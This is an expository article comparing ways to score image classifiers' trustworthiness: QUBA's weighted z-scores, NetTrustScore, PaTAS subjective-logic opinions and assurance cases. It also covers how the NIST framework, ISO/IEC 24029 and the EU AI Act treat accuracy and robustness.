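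QUBA = Σ_i w_i × (s_i − μ_i) / σ_i, divided by Σ_i w_i

Here s_i is the network's result on property i and w_i is its weight. The mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i come from the 326 networks, leaving out the top and bottom 10%. Calibration error and size count negatively.

By default, accuracy, calibration error, class balance and size each have a weight of 1. The three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, and object focus and shape bias have 1/2 each. The weights add up to 6, so size makes up a sixth of the score, as much as accuracy and three times as much as robustness to attacks. Size affects running costs but is an odd thing to count against a network's trustworthiness.

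| Network | QUBA (rank) | Accuracy | Robustness to attacks | OOD robustness | Calibration error | Class balance | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 (1) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.0039 | 0.83 | 87 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 (2) | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.0130 | 0.93 | 69 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 (3) | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.0023 | 0.81 | 88 |
| Hiera-B | 0.95 (4) | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.0130 | 0.93 | 51 |
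| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.94 (5) | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.0048 | 0.82 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.31 (214) | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.0021 | 0.75 | 25 |
| CLIP-L/14 | −0.65 (243) | 0.76 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 0.0110 | 0.89 | 427 |

CLIP-L/14 ranks 243rd, although it is more robust to OOD data and to attacks than all five leaders. Even without dividing by ordinary accuracy, it scores about 0.79 on the unusual pictures, against 0.76 for EVA02-B/14. Somebody who needs to classify sketches and artworks could reasonably choose CLIP-L/14 despite its rank.

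Hesse and colleagues attribute CLIP-L/14's low score mainly to calibration and size. But the two Hiera networks have even higher calibration errors and still rank second and fourth. Most of the gap between CLIP-L/14 and those two must therefore come from accuracy, class balance and size. A user with plenty of memory could set the weight for size to zero, which would probably raise CLIP-L/14's rank a lot.

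### When the weights decide the order

The weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that accuracy has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 4 points, and that accuracy under attack has a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Score, weights 3 and 1 | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 84% (+1) | 10% (−1) | 0.50 | 0 |
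| Network B | 80% (0) | 25% (+0.5) | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The numbers in brackets are standard deviations from the mean. With weights of 3 for accuracy and 1 for robustness, network A scores (3 × 1 − 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.50 and wins. With equal weights, network B wins. The order changes when accuracy counts 1.5 times as much as robustness. Neither choice of weights is an error, because an app that sorts holiday photographs faces few attackers, while a filter for banned images faces many.

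Hesse and colleagues tested how stable their ranking is. When they doubled the weight of one property or group of properties at a time, EVA02-B/14 ranked first in five of the settings, but doubling class balance put the Hiera family first. The score depends little on which networks are used to calculate the means and standard deviations. Hesse and colleagues recalculated both from random samples of 100 networks, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97.

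The ranking depends much more on which test represents each property. When AutoAttack replaced the simple attacks, adversarially trained networks displaced all five leaders. Nearly all ordinary networks score close to zero under AutoAttack, so the mean robustness falls to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.03. The new leader, a ConvNeXt-B with an accuracy of only 0.76, has a robustness of 0.72, about 23 standard deviations above the mean. Even with a weight of one eighteenth, this contributes roughly 1.3 of the network's 1.45 points.

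Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that AutoAttack does not suit their benchmark. The problem seems to come more from the scaling than from the attack. A standard deviation is a poor unit when almost every network scores near zero and a few score near 0.7, and the formula doesn't limit how much one property can add. Capping each property's contribution at, say, three standard deviations would fix this without going back to a weaker test.

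### A minimum standard for every property

A minimum standard prevents this kind of compensation. If the user requires at least 15% accuracy under attack, network A fails whatever its other results. Minimum standards are useful when good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure, such as missing most cancers in one group of patients.

The rule has its own drawbacks. Also requiring 82% accuracy would reject network B, leaving the user with no network. The rule also treats 14.9% and 15.1% as completely different, and it does not rank the networks that pass. Random error adds up too. A good network with a 5% chance of failing each of nine independent tests by bad luck has a 37% chance of failing at least one.

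Minimums depend on the choice of test as much as averages do. A typical network trained with the A1 recipe would meet a minimum robustness of 0.3 under simple attacks but not under AutoAttack. A regulation requiring "robustness of at least 0.3" therefore means little unless it specifies the attack, the norm and the radius.

### NetTrustScore

NetTrustScore rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones. If a is accuracy and c_right and c_wrong are the average confidences in right and wrong answers, then

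NetTrustScore = a × c_right + (1 − a) × (1 − c_wrong)

For the ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues tested, the score is 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × 0.435, which matches the published 0.776 apart from rounding. The other three networks scored 0.739, 0.723 and 0.713. Ranking these four networks by score gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

The score can also reward the overconfidence it is supposed to penalise. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it instead gave every answer a confidence of 1, it would score 0.80. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours the calibrated network, at 0.16 against 0.20 for the overconfident one.

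For medical uses, Wong and colleagues suggest a stronger penalty, which raises one minus the confidence to a power β above 1. In this example, the stronger penalty makes the problem worse, because with β = 2 the calibrated version's score falls to 0.648 while the overconfident version's score stays at 0.80.

Two networks with the same answers and confidences on the test images always get the same NetTrustScore, even if one of them fails under attack, relies on a hospital's tag or treats groups of patients differently. Wong and colleagues also break the score down by class. They found low scores for "screen" and "monitor" in all four networks, which is more useful to a developer than the overall score.

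### Opinions instead of probabilities

Both scores leave out how much evidence there is. Subjective logic, a form of probability theory that keeps ignorance separate, replaces a single probability with an opinion made of trust t, distrust d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. In the version that Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, apply to neural networks, r pieces of favourable evidence and s pieces of unfavourable evidence give

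(t, d, u) = (r, s, 2) / (r + s + 2)

With no evidence, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). With 49 pieces of evidence on each side, it is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). Both become 0.5 when converted to ordinary probabilities with a neutral starting point, although the first is based on no evidence and the second on plenty of evenly split evidence.

PaTAS runs beside a network and works as follows:

1. Someone supplies opinions on the input features and the training labels.
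2. During training, PaTAS forms an opinion on every weight. Small corrections count as favourable evidence and large ones as unfavourable, adjusted for how far the labels deserve trust.
3. For a new input, it discounts the opinion on each feature by the opinion on the weight that the feature passes through, then averages the results at every neuron.
4. The last layer gives an opinion on the answer, which can be limited to the neurons that were active.

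Ouattara and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits. In a third of the training images, they added a small patch to the 6s and 9s and swapped their labels. The network still classified 97.6% of clean 6s correctly, but the trust score for those 6s was 0.503, compared with 0.884 for clean 3s. An accuracy test on clean images would not have revealed this difference in the training data.

However, the patched 6s also had a trust of 0.503, although the network almost always misclassified them. The opinion reflects how the network learned the class and does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had also specified which labels and pixels PaTAS should distrust in this test, so part of the result reflects their own input. In 2020, Wong and colleagues criticised an earlier subjective-logic method for needing such information about the data.

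PaTAS can estimate input opinions by checking how well each pixel fits the training data. That check alone separated digits from pictures of clothing perfectly (AUROC 1.000), while the full system reached 0.975. With a network trained on clothing instead, the check fell to 0.481 and the full system to 0.781. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.988.

A test with randomly changed labels is harder to interpret. Trust fell from 0.998 to 0.682 when 10% of the training labels were wrong, and stayed there at 30% and 50%, so the score could be used to detect wrong labels but not to estimate how many there were. The share of labels that contradicted the network's confident predictions was close to the actual share of wrong labels, at 10%, 29% and 46%, but calculating it requires keeping the training data.

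Subjective logic is therefore a promising way to include uncertainty in a verdict, but PaTAS does not yet combine the properties a buyer has to weigh. It has no input for fairness or certified robustness, and the opinions it produces can be no more reliable than the ones it starts from.

### Assurance arguments

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often use a structured argument, called an assurance case or safety case. It starts from a claim about a particular system in a particular place and states why the evidence supports it. A small part of one for a hospital might read:

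- **Claim:** the network misses at most 1% of urgent scans in this hospital.
- **Evidence:** it missed none of 300 urgent scans drawn at random from last year's records, which supports the claim at 95% confidence.
- **Assumption:** next year's scans will resemble last year's.
- **Doubt:** the hospital will replace its scanner in spring.
- **Response:** staff will repeat the test on the new scanner before the network reads its images.

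This format makes it obvious when a measurement is irrelevant. A proof of robustness at a radius of 2/255 supports a claim about tiny pixel changes but not one about the new scanner. The format also gives people a way to handle conflicting results. If one network resists attacks better and another handles blur better, whoever makes the argument has to state whether attacks or blur threaten patients.

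The weakness is that people can write an argument to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Independent reviewers who look for reasons to doubt the argument reduce this risk, but their work takes time. Two arguments about two networks are also much harder to compare than two numbers.

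### What official documents ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It expects the characteristics to conflict and asks organisations to resolve the conflicts openly, with reasons that suit the context.

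The ISO/IEC 24029 series is narrower, covering only the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of methods, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which include verifiers. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes the scope of Part 2 as how to select, apply and manage formal methods. That scope statement includes no required radius or certified accuracy, and no rule for a network that does well on robustness but badly on something else.

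According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU AI Act will legally require high-risk systems to achieve and maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The article gives no figure, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that providers should declare the expected performance in the instructions for use. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist by the German research institute, also treats choosing accuracy thresholds as a judgement about context.

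These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates after that year's amendments:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* attaches the same two dates to the article itself.

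Harmonised standards may provide more detail. The Act presumes that a system which follows them meets the matching requirements, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, says their role is to define how to meet those requirements in practice. But by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. The relevant texts are still drafts, including one on accuracy and robustness in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* and one on accuracy alone in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

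Article 9 is the closest the Act comes to a rule for conflicts between measures. It calls for providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact and to find an appropriate balance, but it does not define that balance. If adversarial training makes a network more robust but less accurate, neither the Act nor the NIST framework specifies which to favor, so the provider will have to choose and defend its choice.

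### One score or a profile?

The best argument for a single score is that people will combine the results anyway. A buyer who reads nine columns of figures also weights them, usually without noticing, and may give the most weight to the most familiar column. A published formula makes the weights visible, so others can dispute them. A single score also lets non-specialists compare hundreds of networks, which nobody can do with hundreds of assurance cases.

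But a score also gives developers a target, and the easiest way to raise it may do users little good. Improving calibration error by one standard deviation adds about 0.17 to a QUBA score, while only 0.14 separates first place from fifth. The fifth network might therefore overtake the first through temperature scaling, which changes none of its answers. The new ranking would not help a buyer who already planned to recalibrate every candidate.

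Reporting each measurement separately would show that only calibration had changed. It also lets people with different needs use the results relevant to them, as with CLIP-L/14 and the sketches. However, developers can advertise their best result without mentioning the worst, which buyers then have to find themselves.

For most decisions, combining the rules seems better than using any one alone. The user first sets minimums for the few measurements on which a poor result can't be offset by strengths elsewhere, then ranks the networks that pass by a weighted score. Publishing every measurement alongside the score lets a hospital with different priorities redo the ranking. The hospital still needs a separate argument that the network is trustworthy for its own patients, because no score calculated on ImageNet can establish that.
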